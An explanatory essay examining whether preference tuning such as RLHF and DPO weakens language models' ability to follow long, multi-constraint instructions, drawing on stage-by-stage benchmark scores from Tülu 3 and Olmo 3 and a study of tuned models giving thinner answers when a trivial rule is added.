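# Does preference tuning make models worse at following long, detailed instructions?

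## What preference tuning is and what counts as a loss

Preference tuning trains a language or image model on judgments about which of two outputs is better. It became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022, and since late 2023 few developers have released a serious chat model without it. People or other models make the judgments, and most of the requests in the public data are short, such as a question, a small writing task or a few turns of chat. People also give models much longer requests, with a dozen or more requirements on content, format and tone. The question is whether training on short requests makes a model worse at following long ones.

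### The stages of training

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. The result, called a base model, continues the text it is given, so it may not answer a request. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) reproduces an early example in which a model was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and produced another request, about gravity.

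All training after that point is post-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides it into three methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to reproduce example answers to requests. In preference tuning, they train it to produce outputs like the ones that judges picked. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each output, for instance by comparing a mathematical result with the known answer, and sets the reward. The developers of Tülu 3, an openly documented model from 2024, trained it on about a million example answers in SFT, then on about a million preference pairs, then on about 10,000 prompts in a small RLVR run.

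According to Lambert, SFT teaches the question-and-answer format and basic instruction following. Preference tuning mostly changes style and other qualities that are hard to measure, with a smaller gain in capability. So if a model gets worse at following long requests during preference tuning, the tuning has probably damaged something the model learned in SFT.

### How a model learns from comparisons

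Suppose a judge reads a request $x$ and two answers, and prefers $y_c$ (the chosen answer) to $y_r$ (the rejected one). A reward model $r$ gives each answer a single score. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952, turns the two scores into a probability:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

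The probability that the judge prefers the chosen answer depends only on how far its score exceeds the other answer's score. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Developers see only the choices, not the true scores, so they fit the reward model by minimizing $-\log P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x)$ over all their pairs. This loss is large for pairs that the reward model ranks in the wrong order.

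The language model then writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of its starting checkpoint (a checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at one point in its training). Jurafsky and Martin warn that without this penalty, the model would typically forget what it learned in pretraining as it was trained to increase its reward on a fairly small amount of preference data.

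Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same goal without a separate reward model. Its inventors rewrote the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities. The rewriting produces an unwieldy sum over every possible answer, but the sum is the same for both answers in a pair and cancels when one subtracts the scores. What remains is a loss that developers can compute directly from the pairs:

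$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_c) - \Delta(y_r)]\big), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from before the stage began, and $\Delta(y)$ is the change in the log-probability of an answer $y$ from the frozen copy to the model in training. The loss falls as $\Delta$ for the chosen answer rises relative to $\Delta$ for the rejected one, and $\beta$ sets how closely the training holds the model to the frozen copy. Only the gap between the two changes matters, so the loss can fall even when both answers become less probable. Lambert points out that this often happens in practice, with the rejected answer's probability falling more, and that some researchers think the freed probability goes to outputs that appear nowhere in the data.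 How much harm this does is not well understood.

Preference tuning works much the same way for image models. Judges compare two pictures made from the same text prompt, and developers either train a reward model on the choices or adapt the DPO loss to the image generator.

With either method, each comparison records a single judgment of the whole output. If an answer lost because it ignored a word limit, the data do not include that reason, and the model has to learn it from many other pairs in which length and preference are correlated.

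### Constraints and two ways to count them

A constraint is one requirement that an output can meet or miss, and a specification is a request that sets many constraints. For example, this short specification sets five: "Write a product description for a steel water bottle. Keep it under 60 words, mention the two-year guarantee, use British spelling, avoid the word 'perfect', and end with a question." A brief for a report or a piece of software can easily have thirty.

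Suppose a model writes a good description that meets four of the five constraints and misses only the word limit. Its per-constraint rate, the share of individual constraints met, is 80%. Its all-constraint rate, the share of requests for which the output meets every constraint, is zero because the model failed the only request. If the outputs for four such requests meet five, four, four and five constraints, the per-constraint rate is 18 out of 20, or 90%, and the all-constraint rate is two out of four, or 50%. A single miss fails the whole request, so small per-constraint losses add up as requests include more constraints.

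### The suspicion

The fourteenth clause of a long request can influence preference tuning only if the data contains requests with at least fourteen clauses, some pairs of answers differ on the fourteenth, and that difference affects which answer the judge prefers. If the judged requests are short, the first condition fails, and nothing in the training rewards meeting a fourteenth clause.

Even if preference tuning doesn't reward following long requests, the model may not get worse at it. A model that learned the skill during SFT could keep it, especially because the penalty for drift holds the model near its starting point. The skill would decline only if training changed something it depends on. For example, training might reward smooth, conventional answers so consistently that the model gives one even when the user asks for something awkward.

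Preference tuning can make a model worse at some tasks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, describes an "alignment tax", in which the model did worse on several public language datasets after reinforcement learning on customers' prompts. Mixing pretraining text into the training reduced the decline, but the model still did worse than its base model, GPT-3, on two reading-comprehension datasets and on translation.

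But skills also spread beyond the judged requests. InstructGPT could follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code, though both were a tiny minority of its fine-tuning data. Lambert likewise writes that reinforcement learning tends to leave a model's general capabilities intact. Training on short requests could erode a model's ability to follow long instructions, but we need measurements to know whether it does.

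### How long the judged requests are

The premise is easy to check for public language data. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) gives mean prompt lengths for ten open preference datasets, and *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives them for six, including some of the same ones. Both use a Llama 3 tokenizer. As a rule of thumb, 100 tokens are about 75 English words.

| Dataset | Mean prompt tokens, *RLHF Workflow* | Mean prompt tokens, Le and colleagues |
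|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 21.5 | 61 |
| Argilla-Math | 36.5 | – |
| RAIL | – | 137 |
| OpenOrca | 153.3 | – |
| HH-RLHF | 160.4 | 162 (helpful part), 149 (harmless part) |
| UltraFeedback | 161.5 | 182 |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 172.8 | – |
| SHP | 186.2 | – |
| UltraInteract | 507.4 | – |
| HelpSteer | 530 | – |
| HelpSteer3 | – | 565 |
| Capybara | 634.5 | – |

Most of the means are below 190 tokens, or roughly 140 words. The exceptions are UltraInteract, HelpSteer and Capybara, which together supply about a quarter of the roughly 849,000 pairs in the ten sets that *RLHF Workflow* covers.

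Token counts are a poor measure of how many constraints a prompt contains, however, and they probably overstate how much detailed instruction is in the data. An HH-RLHF prompt includes the earlier turns of a conversation, and an SHP prompt is a Reddit post. Capybara, the longest set in the table, consists of multi-turn dialogues, and UltraInteract consists of reasoning problems. Prompts like these can run to 600 tokens and still ask for one thing. The same caution applies to newer data for models that use software tools. *TOUMAII* (2026) is a set of 4.5 million preference pairs whose prompts include both a conversation history and a catalogue of available tools. These prompts may well be long, but a catalogue is mostly reference material, not instructions.

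Means also hide how much prompt lengths vary. The prompts for InstructGPT's reward model averaged 199 tokens, but half had 64 or fewer, and the longest had 2,032. So the typical judged request is shorter than the table suggests, though a few are much longer. Researchers sometimes remove the longest samples. For example, *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) dropped UltraFeedback samples above 2,048 tokens, and samples above 1,024 tokens from a set of Reddit posts with summaries.

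Le and colleagues came close to testing whether a reward model trained on short prompts judges answers to long ones badly. They trained Llama reward models with 8 billion parameters on one dataset and measured how often each picked the preferred answer in another, where guessing would give 50%. On test pairs from HelpSteer3, which has long prompts, the model trained on HelpSteer3 was right 79.3% of the time, while the model trained on the helpful part of HH-RLHF, which has short prompts, was right 67.8% of the time. Transfer from long prompts to short ones was no better. On HH-RLHF pairs, the HelpSteer3 model scored 61.0%, against 72.6% for the model trained on HH-RLHF. The datasets also differ in the style of their answers and in how annotators judged them, and the researchers say they cannot separate these causes.

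All of this concerns public data. The developers of the leading closed models have not released full details of their training, and their preference data may contain far more long specifications than the public datasets do.

### Three claims, of which one is erosion

Reports that preference-tuned models have trouble with several constraints date back to the start of the modern method. The 2022 InstructGPT paper lists among the model's simple mistakes that its performance "degrades when instructions contain multiple explicit constraints", and gives as an example a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. This was an informal observation, and the paper gives no count to support it. The same paper reports that InstructGPT followed explicit constraints more often than GPT-3 did. Its preference data also included constraints, since OpenAI's labelers marked about a quarter of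 the reward model's training prompts as containing explicit constraints other than safety ones.

The two findings sound contradictory only because "worse with many constraints" can mean three different things.

"Worse" can mean that long requests are harder for any model, and there is good evidence that they are. *LIFT* (2026), a benchmark for instruction following, reports results by constraint density, the number of constraints in each section of a document. Each step up in density lowered performance by almost nothing for Kimi K3, about 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and 5.5% for the much smaller GPT-5 nano. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) reports that models got worse at the task itself even when the added constraints were so self-evident that they should have changed nothing. Many strong models with 30 to 70 billion parameters kept only about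 65% to 85% of their original performance, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost some too. Both papers' findings describe models at one moment, so they would hold even if preference tuning had improved every model in the sample. A preliminary analysis in the second paper suggests that reinforcement learning may make models more robust to added constraints.

One kind of loss is erosion, a fall in constraint following from the checkpoint before a training stage to the checkpoint after it, measured on the same requests with the same scoring. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) compares three reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models their developers trained them from, and finds that the reasoning models follow instructions less well on two standard tests. Because the stage in between was training for reasoning, the result shows that post-training can erode instruction following, but not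 whether preference tuning does.

Or it can mean that tuning helps short requests more than long ones. Suppose a model's all-constraint rate rises from 70% to 80% on short requests and from 40% to 43% on long ones. The gap has grown from 30 points to 37, so a user who moves from short requests to long ones will notice a steeper drop, even though the model has improved on both. If the rate on long requests had fallen from 40% to 36%, that would be erosion, whatever happened on short ones.

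Only the second claim answers the question of whether preference tuning makes models worse. Many studies cannot test it because they compare a base model with a fully tuned one, and at least two training stages separate them. Suppose a model met 20% of long requests in full as a base model, 60% after SFT and 52% after preference tuning. Comparing only the first and last figures would show a gain of 32 points and hide the loss of eight. Such a comparison can also lead researchers to blame preference tuning for damage that SFT did. InstructGPT beat GPT-3 on explicit constraints, but that finding alone doesn't show how much each stage contributed.

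Newer training recipes make it harder to compare a model before and after preference tuning. According to Lambert, the last stage of DeepSeek R1's training mixed verifiable rewards with preference reward models, and several 2026 developers train specialist models and then merge their skills into one model. Models built in these ways may not have separate checkpoints from just before and just after preference tuning. The clearest evidence therefore comes from open models whose developers ran the stages one at a time and published a checkpoint after each.

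## Open models scored before and after preference tuning

Tülu 3's scores count against the idea that preference tuning makes models worse at following long, detailed instructions. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports how the version with 8 billion parameters scored after each stage on IFEval, a test of simple constraint following. The model met every constraint in 72.8% of requests after SFT, 81.1% after DPO, and 82.4% after a final RLVR stage. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for the same three stages on IFBench, a harder test built from new constraints. Those scores also rose, from 20.7% to 25.5% and then 28.9%.

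The larger versions gained less. DPO raised the IFEval score from 82.1% to 82.6% at 70 billion parameters and from 82.4% to 85.0% at 405 billion. Both started almost ten points above the small model, so they had less room to improve. The score did not fall at any of the three sizes.

### What IFEval and IFBench measure

IFEval has 541 requests, each with up to three constraints drawn from 25 templates. A typical constraint requires exactly three paragraphs, a certain keyword or an answer in lower case, and a short Python function checks whether the output complies. By 2025 many leading models scored above 80%, including some with as few as 2 billion parameters. Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that developers had trained their models so heavily on those 25 templates that the scores were no longer a good measure of how well the models followed other constraints.

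They built IFBench to find out. It has 58 new constraints, which they wrote by hand or collected from people who use language models. One constraint is to keep a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. They added one or two constraints to each of 300 unreleased user prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chats. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50%, although the task and the scoring were the same as in IFEval.

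Each test produces four scores. The prompt-level score is the all-constraint rate, and the instruction-level score is the per-constraint rate. Either can be strict or loose. The loose version checks the output again after removing its first or last line and some font markers, so an otherwise correct answer doesn't fail because of an opening such as "Sure, here is your poem". The four scores can differ widely for the same model. *STAIF* (2026), a paper on training models to follow complex instructions, reports IFEval scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that range from 69.4% (prompt-level, strict) to 81.0% (instruction-level, loose). The IFEval scores for Tülu 3 are prompt-level and loose.

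Average scores also don't show which constraints a model misses. After DPO, Tülu 3 8B met 94.2% of IFEval's formatting constraints but 68.6% of its length constraints. On IFBench, it met 45.3% of the counting constraints but 7.0% of those about individual words. DPO improved the model on IFBench's unfamiliar constraints, but it still failed about three quarters of the requests.

### Where Tülu 3's gain came from

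The preference data makes the gain less surprising. Lambert and colleagues took prompts from their SFT data and other public sets, and had four models from a pool answer each one. For some prompts, Tülu 3's own SFT checkpoint wrote one of the answers. GPT-4o then rated every answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. They used the answer with the highest mean rating as the chosen response and a random answer with a lower mean as the rejected response.

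Under this scheme, an answer that breaks a constraint can still beat one that follows the instructions perfectly. Ratings of 3 for instruction following and 5 on the other three criteria average 4.5, while ratings of 5 for instruction following and 4 on the other three average 4.25.

The 8B model's mix has 271,409 preference pairs, well below the roughly one million that Lambert's later book gives for Tülu 3. Three sets made for constraint following supply 96,212 of the pairs in the 8B mix, or 35%. The largest of the three has 65,530 pairs and consists of existing instructions with added constraints of the types listed in IFEval. Another 10,792 pairs use WildChat prompts that GPT-4 had flagged as containing a constraint.

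For the remaining 19,890 pairs, called Persona IF, GPT-4o rewrote each request to relax one constraint, and the developers used an answer to the relaxed request as the rejected answer to the original. The rejected answer therefore misses a constraint by design, a contrast that ordinary comparisons rarely provide.

Lambert and colleagues tested the effect of these sets. Persona IF clearly raised IFEval scores above those from a baseline mix and only slightly lowered the model's average across tests. Similar sets for mathematics and code did not improve those skills.

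The set with added constraints helped much less. The developers generated more than 66,000 further pairs of this kind and ran the chosen answers through programs that check constraints. Only about 26,000 passed, so in roughly 60% of the pairs, the answer GPT-4o rated higher had broken at least one constraint. Training on the 26,000 pairs that passed raised IFEval by only one point. One likely reason is that the programs checked only the chosen answers. If the rejected answer also met the constraints, the model could not learn to follow them from comparing the two. The final mix used the unchecked version of the set, together with Persona IF, because that combination did well on both IFEval and the overall average.

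Training on a correctly labeled pair may still not change what the model does. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that DPO's loss can fall while the model still prefers the rejected answer. Suppose the SFT checkpoint gives an answer that breaks the word limit a log-probability 5 units higher than one that keeps it. If training narrows the gap to 3 units, the loss falls, but the model still favors the overlong answer. The gradient also weakens as the gap shrinks, so training may never close it. Whether this happened in Tülu 3 is unknown, but the result is a reason to expect DPO to work better on constraints that the SFT checkpoint already meets fairly often.

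Most of the gain did not depend on GPT-4o or on strong answers. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) kept Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint and prompts but replaced all the answers. The chosen answers came from a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, and the rejected ones from the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B, with no judge.

| Training data for DPO | IFEval score |
|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 71.3 |
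| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 75.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 78.6 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | 80.4 |

The third set of small-model pairs achieved about 80% of the original gain. Qwen 2.5 3B scores only 64.0% on IFEval, so Tülu 3 can't have improved by copying a model that was better at constraints. It learned from the difference between that model's answers and those of the 1.5B model, which scores 44.2%. (Geng and colleagues' scores for the two official checkpoints are 0.7 and 1.5 points below the ones Lambert and colleagues published, a reminder that small differences between papers mean little.)

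However, the prompts still came from Tülu 3, and a third of them were from the constraint sets. Geng and colleagues used far fewer constraint prompts in another experiment. They sampled 50,000 prompts from Tülu 3's SFT data, about 3% of which is the purpose-made constraint set, and trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B Llama model. IFEval rose from 78.2% to 80.0%. When they reversed the pairs, training the model to prefer the weaker answers, the score was 78.6%. If the contrast between the answers explained the whole gain, this reversal should have lowered the score below 78.2%, so part of the 1.8-point gain is probably noise or some general effect of further training.

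In *Less Data, Better Alignment*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested preference tuning without purpose-made constraint data. Their starting model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, scored 52.7% on IFEval. From that model, they separately ran SFT on 10,000 chosen answers from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and DPO on 10,000 pairs. Averaged over four training runs each, SFT scored 52.3% and DPO 54.9%, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.7 points respectively. Five other published preference methods scored between 53.5% and 54.3%, so all six improved slightly on the starting model.

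The gain from DPO is about 12 requests out of 541. The experiment also trained only added weights, equal to about 2% of the model's size, which may have limited both improvement and damage. Still, general preference data did not make this model worse at simple constraints.

### Olmo 3, where DPO lowered some scores

Olmo 3 is a more recent model family from the Allen Institute for AI, which also built Tülu 3. Its Instruct models answer directly, and its Think models write out their reasoning first. The institute trained both kinds with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives scores after each stage, but only the SFT and DPO scores matter here.

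| Model | IFEval, SFT | IFEval, DPO | IFBench, SFT | IFBench, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Instruct | 81.7 | 82.0 | 27.4 | 29.3 |
| 32B Instruct | 87.7 | 87.3 | 29.7 | 36.3 |
| 7B Think | 77.9 | 75.9 | 30.0 | 28.3 |
| 32B Think | 83.7 | 82.3 | 37.0 | 34.4 |

DPO lowered both scores for both Think models. If the drops are real, they count as erosion as defined above. RLVR then more than made up the loss. Ettinger and colleagues write that precise instruction following improves across the stages, which is true of the Think models from SFT to the finished model, but not at the DPO stage.

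The drops are small enough that they need to be compared with random variation between runs. When Ettinger and colleagues ran IFEval three times on each of 14 models, the scores had an average standard deviation of about 0.9 points. The 7B Think scores are means of three runs, so the difference between two of them should vary by about 0.7 points through chance alone. The 7B model's drop of 2.0 points is nearly three times that. The 32B Think result is less clear because another table in the paper shows a drop of 3.3 points (83.9 to 80.6) instead of 1.4. On IFBench, the drops amount to about five requests out of 300 for the 7B model and eight for the 32B, and the paper doesn't report how much scores on that test vary between runs.

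None of these four figures would be convincing alone, but they all point the same way, so the Think models most likely had a small but real loss. The 0.4-point fall for 32B Instruct is well within the noise, and that model's IFBench score rose by 6.6 points.

A developer who looked only at the average score would have missed the slight loss in instruction following, because the same DPO stage improved the models' reasoning and made their answers more appealing to a judge. The 7B Think model's score rose from 57.6% to 62.7% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and from 43.9% to 50.6% on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers with those of a reference model. The 32B Think model also improved on both.

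The choice of preference pairs probably explains much of the difference between Think and Instruct. For the Think models, every chosen answer came from Qwen 3 32B and every rejected answer from Qwen 3 0.6B. The Instruct data also included pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged, and prompts from the constraint sets made up 16% of it, against 11% for Think. While developing the 7B Instruct model, Ettinger and colleagues trained one SFT checkpoint on several kinds of preference data:

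| Preference data | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 83.2 | 23.8 |
| Older data, from Olmo 2 | 84.5 | 35.2 |
| GPT-judged pairs, first attempt | 80.8 | 47.5 |
| GPT-judged pairs with worse rejected answers | 82.3 | 47.0 |
| Large model over small model | 78.6 | 46.1 |
| Large over small, plus GPT-judged pairs | 83.0 | 49.8 |

Every dataset roughly doubled the AlpacaEval score or came fairly close, but final IFEval scores ranged from 4.6 points below the starting checkpoint's to 1.3 above it. The largest drop came from pairing a large model's responses with a small one's, the only kind of pair used for the Think models. Adding GPT-judged pairs nearly restored the original IFEval score.

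It is harder to say why the large-over-small pairs did harm here when the same approach had raised Tülu 3's IFEval score by seven points. One difference is that Tülu 3 started at 71.3%, while the Olmo 3 checkpoint started at 83.2% and already met most of the constraints that such pairs could teach. Bad examples are an unlikely cause, since the large model, Qwen 3 32B, scores 86.5% on IFEval. Length might be involved, because Ettinger and colleagues found that the large model's answers tended to be longer, and a model that learns to write more will break more length limits. But they did not isolate the cause, and the two experiments also differ in the models that wrote the answers.

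Selection also affected the scores of all the official checkpoints. Lambert and colleagues chose a data mix that did well on their development tests, which included IFEval, and Ettinger and colleagues tried several learning rates and dataset sizes before picking a checkpoint on similar grounds. These results therefore come from teams that tracked constraint following and had put constraints into the data. A team that did neither could easily have released a model like the 78.6% one, which had a much better overall average than the SFT checkpoint.

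### From three constraints to fifteen

The evidence so far shows that preference tuning does not have to harm simple constraint following, and that it helps with suitable data. The Olmo 3 results show that it can also do harm. Neither finding is strong evidence about how models follow long specifications, because an IFEval request has at most three constraints and an IFBench request at most two. None of the stage-by-stage scores above comes from a test with ten or more constraints per request.

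One could argue that the gain on short requests should carry over to long ones, and even grow. Suppose, for simplicity, that every IFEval request had two constraints and that a model met each one independently. Tülu 3 8B's scores of 72.8% after SFT and 81.1% after DPO would then imply that it met each constraint about 85% and 90% of the time, respectively. At those rates, it would meet all the constraints in a fifteen-constraint request 9% of the time after SFT and 21% of the time after DPO.

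The assumption that these rates hold on crowded requests is weak. If the DPO checkpoint's rate fell to 84% on those requests while the SFT checkpoint's stayed at 85%, the DPO model would complete only 7% of them, and preference tuning would have made it worse at following long specifications. A six-point drop is plausible, since the LIFT results showed that crowding hurts some models' performance much more than others'. IFEval doesn't show whether DPO changes how well a model performs on crowded requests.

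Models that had mastered IFEval's 25 constraint templates did badly on the 58 others in IFBench, even though the requests were of the same kind and were scored the same way. If skill at following constraints carries over so poorly to new types, there is little reason to assume it carries over to five times as many constraints.

Long specifications differ from these tests in other ways too. IFBench puts its constraints after the task, where they are easy to find, while an important requirement in a real brief may be in the middle of the sixth paragraph. Both tests include only constraints that a short program can check, which excludes most requirements on content and tone. Lambert and colleagues also capped DPO sequences at 2,048 tokens in training, so a prompt and its answer together could be only about 1,500 words long. Tülu 3 improved on requests that are much like those in its preference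 data and unlike a thirty-clause brief.

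## Tuned models that say less when one rule is added

IFEval and IFBench check whether an answer obeys its constraints, but not how good the rest of the answer is, so a model could pass both while saying much less than usual. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) found in *One Token Away from Collapse* that seven tuned models gave much less substantial answers when a question came with a trivial rule, such as a ban on commas.

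They wrote 40 questions that call for several paragraphs, such as how vaccines work or how to start a small business, and asked each one with and without an added rule. Six of the eight rules banned a single thing: commas, colons, semicolons, lists, the word "the", or a group of five connecting words such as "however". The other two combined the comma ban with the colon ban or the list ban. For each of the 320 combinations, a judge model read the two answers side by side, in random order, and rated each from 1 to 10 for comprehensiveness, meaning how thoroughly it covered the topic. With GPT-4o as the judge, every model did worse under the rules:

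| Tuned model | Change in mean rating | Pairs in which the answer without the rule won |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | −17.4% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | −25.9% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −31.0% | 99.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | −34.7% | 99.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | −37.7% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | −37.9% | 99.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | −48.1% | 99.7% |

The percentages describe ratings, not amounts of content. For Llama 8B, the mean rating fell from 8.89 to 6.59. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings of three of the models fell by 18% to 49%.

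The models usually obeyed the added rule, Llama 8B in 93.7% of its answers and Qwen 2.5 in 95.6%. The main exception was the colon ban, which Llama 8B obeyed only 65.8% of the time because it kept writing headings such as "Step 1:". A program that checks constraints would have passed most of these answers. RLVR can produce a more extreme version of the problem, in which an answer meets the constraint but ignores the request. Olmo 3 7B Instruct met every constraint in 82% of IFEval requests after DPO, yet it lost more than most of the other models when a rule was added.

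The size of the loss had little to do with how hard a rule was to follow. Few explanations need a semicolon, yet banning it led to a loss of 41.5% for Qwen 2.5 and 25.6% for Llama 8B. Banning lists, which changes the layout of the whole answer, led to losses of only 18.4% and 16.8%. Adding a second rule did not reliably increase the loss. In all four models with a published breakdown, the comma ban caused a smaller loss when combined with the list ban than on its own. For Qwen 2.5, the loss fell from 71.0% to 51.0%. The list ban also included an instruction to write in flowing paragraphs, and a model may cope better when told what to do as well as what to avoid.

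Hardly anyone asks for an explanation without commas, so Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also tested two models on four instructions that a company might give its chatbot.

| Instruction | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a professional tone | −12.6% | −20.2% |
| Leave out the opening pleasantry | −17.6% | −40.4% |
| Hedge instead of making definite claims | −26.4% | −26.8% |
| Use plain language | −33.1% | −50.1% |

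Some of the plain-language loss is intended, since that instruction told the model to avoid technical terms. It is stranger that Qwen cut its answers from 448 words to 113 when told not to open with pleasantries such as "Certainly!". The researchers think the opening phrase leads the model into its usual long format, so banning the phrase leads to a different kind of answer. But the instruction also told the model to start directly with the first substantive sentence, and people who write that often want a short answer. None of the 40 questions specified a length, so a short answer broke no instruction.

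### How much content disappears

A shorter answer could contain the same information in fewer words, so ten people with graduate-level training in science or engineering compared 960 pairs without knowing which answer had been written under a rule. Comprehensiveness ratings for answers written under a rule were lower by 17.4% for Mistral, 27.0% for Llama 8B and 46.9% for Qwen 2.5, close to GPT-4o's figures. Ratings for conciseness and readability fell less, so the raters were probably reacting more to missing content than to a plainer layout.

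The researchers also had GPT-4o list the factual claims in the original answers to eight questions and check whether each claim appeared in the answers written under a rule. On average, 49.8% did. The paper doesn't report how many claims reappear when a model answers the same question twice without a rule, so it's unclear how much of the loss the rule caused.

Mistral's answers under the list ban suggest that an equally good second answer may keep well under 100% of the original claims. They were slightly longer than the originals, and GPT-4o rated them only 2.8% less comprehensive across the full set of questions, but they kept only 59% of the original claims. If an equally good second answer keeps about 60%, keeping 50% is a modest loss. Qwen 2.5 kept 38%, which is harder to explain as ordinary variation between answers.

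### Why the loss is easy to miss

Many evaluations have a judge model grade each answer separately. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues did this for Llama 8B, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rules lowered the score by 3.5% on average. When the same judge saw the answers side by side, the drop was 23.4%. For the rule banning lists, the judge found no drop when it graded answers separately and a 12.9% drop when it saw them side by side. The short answers tend to be accurate and clear, and a judge that reads one by itself can't compare it with a longer answer to see what is missing.

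Part of the gap may come from the grading instructions. The judge that graded one answer at a time scored four qualities, including clarity, and had instructions to ignore formatting. The side-by-side judge had instructions to use the full scale and to count "structured explanation" toward comprehensiveness. An answer that lost its headings and numbered steps could therefore lose points only in the side-by-side grading.

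Side-by-side grading can also exaggerate differences. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that irrelevant features that a judge model favors flipped its preference in about 35% of side-by-side comparisons, compared with 9% when it scored answers separately. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini gave two sets of answers average scores only 0.19 points apart on a ten-point scale. It still picked winners when forced to choose, and often picked differently when asked again.

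The judges of the comma-free answers were far more consistent than that. The comma ban also cut Llama 8B's answers from 685 tokens to 297. The loss is real, but 23.4% may overstate it. The human ratings don't establish how large it is, because the raters also compared answers side by side.

### Two tests of the cause

The models may have been unable to write a full answer under the rule, or they may have been able to but tended not to. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested which was true by having three models answer without the rule and then rewrite their answers to follow it.

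For example, Qwen 2.5 wrote 402 words on how vaccines work. When asked the same question with a ban on "the", it wrote a single paragraph of 55 words. When it rewrote its first answer under the ban, it produced 323 words and kept the content, including all seven numbered steps, though the wording was slightly odd ("When vaccine enters a body"). Over ten questions and two bans, Llama 8B's answers averaged 49% of their normal length when it answered under the ban directly and 96% when it rewrote its normal answer. The figures were 52% and 91% for Mistral, and 13% and 59% for Qwen 2.5.

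So the models can write long answers under these rules, although rewriting recovered only 40% of the length for Qwen when it couldn't use commas. The improvement could have come from the draft or from the prompt, because only the rewriting prompt told the model to stay comprehensive. Asking for a comprehensive answer without commas in a single step would separate the two effects. If that were enough to restore the length, most people could avoid the problem by saying how much detail they want.

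The second test checked whether the length of an answer could be predicted from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The researchers recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts answer length from those activations. They scored the probe by $R^2$, the share of the variation in length that it accounts for. A perfect probe scores 1, one that always guesses the average scores 0, and one that does worse than that scores below 0.

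The best probes' $R^2$ ranged from 0.51 for Mistral to 0.94 for Qwen3. Across five tuned models, $R^2$ was higher where comprehensiveness fell more. For the base versions of Llama 8B and Qwen 2.5, $R^2$ was negative. The researchers conclude that tuning causes models to settle on a short answer as soon as they have processed the prompt.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Two-thirds of the prompts contained a ban, and in the rewriting experiment the same two bans had cut Qwen 2.5's one-step answers to 9% and 16% of their normal length. A probe that detected only whether a ban was present could therefore predict Qwen's answer lengths quite well. It would also do best on the models whose answers shrink most, which may be why $R^2$ rises with the loss. In Qwen 2.5, the probe already reached an $R^2$ of 0.77 at the first layer tested, before the network had done much processing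 of the prompt.

Answer length is also predictable without these bans. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used slightly more complex probes on ordinary prompts and predicted answer length in tuned models. Their predictions for base models were weaker but still better than chance. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues may have found negative results partly because they had too little data, since they fitted the base-model probes to 30 samples and the others to 120.

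### Did tuning cause the collapse?

The main evidence against tuning comes from giving three base models the same questions and rules. These are GPT-4o's mean comprehensiveness ratings:

| Model | Base, no rule | Base, with rule | Tuned, no rule | Tuned, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.36 | 5.88 | 8.89 | 6.59 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.82 | 6.23 | 8.97 | 4.66 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.01 | 5.33 | 8.28 | 6.84 |

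The rules lowered the base models' ratings by 8% for Llama and 11% for Mistral, and raised Qwen's by 7%. The difference between base and tuned models is large for Qwen, clear for Llama and slight for Mistral. It also varies by rule. Banning "the" lowered base Llama's ratings about as much as tuned Llama's (23% and 24%), and lowered base Mistral's slightly more than tuned Mistral's.

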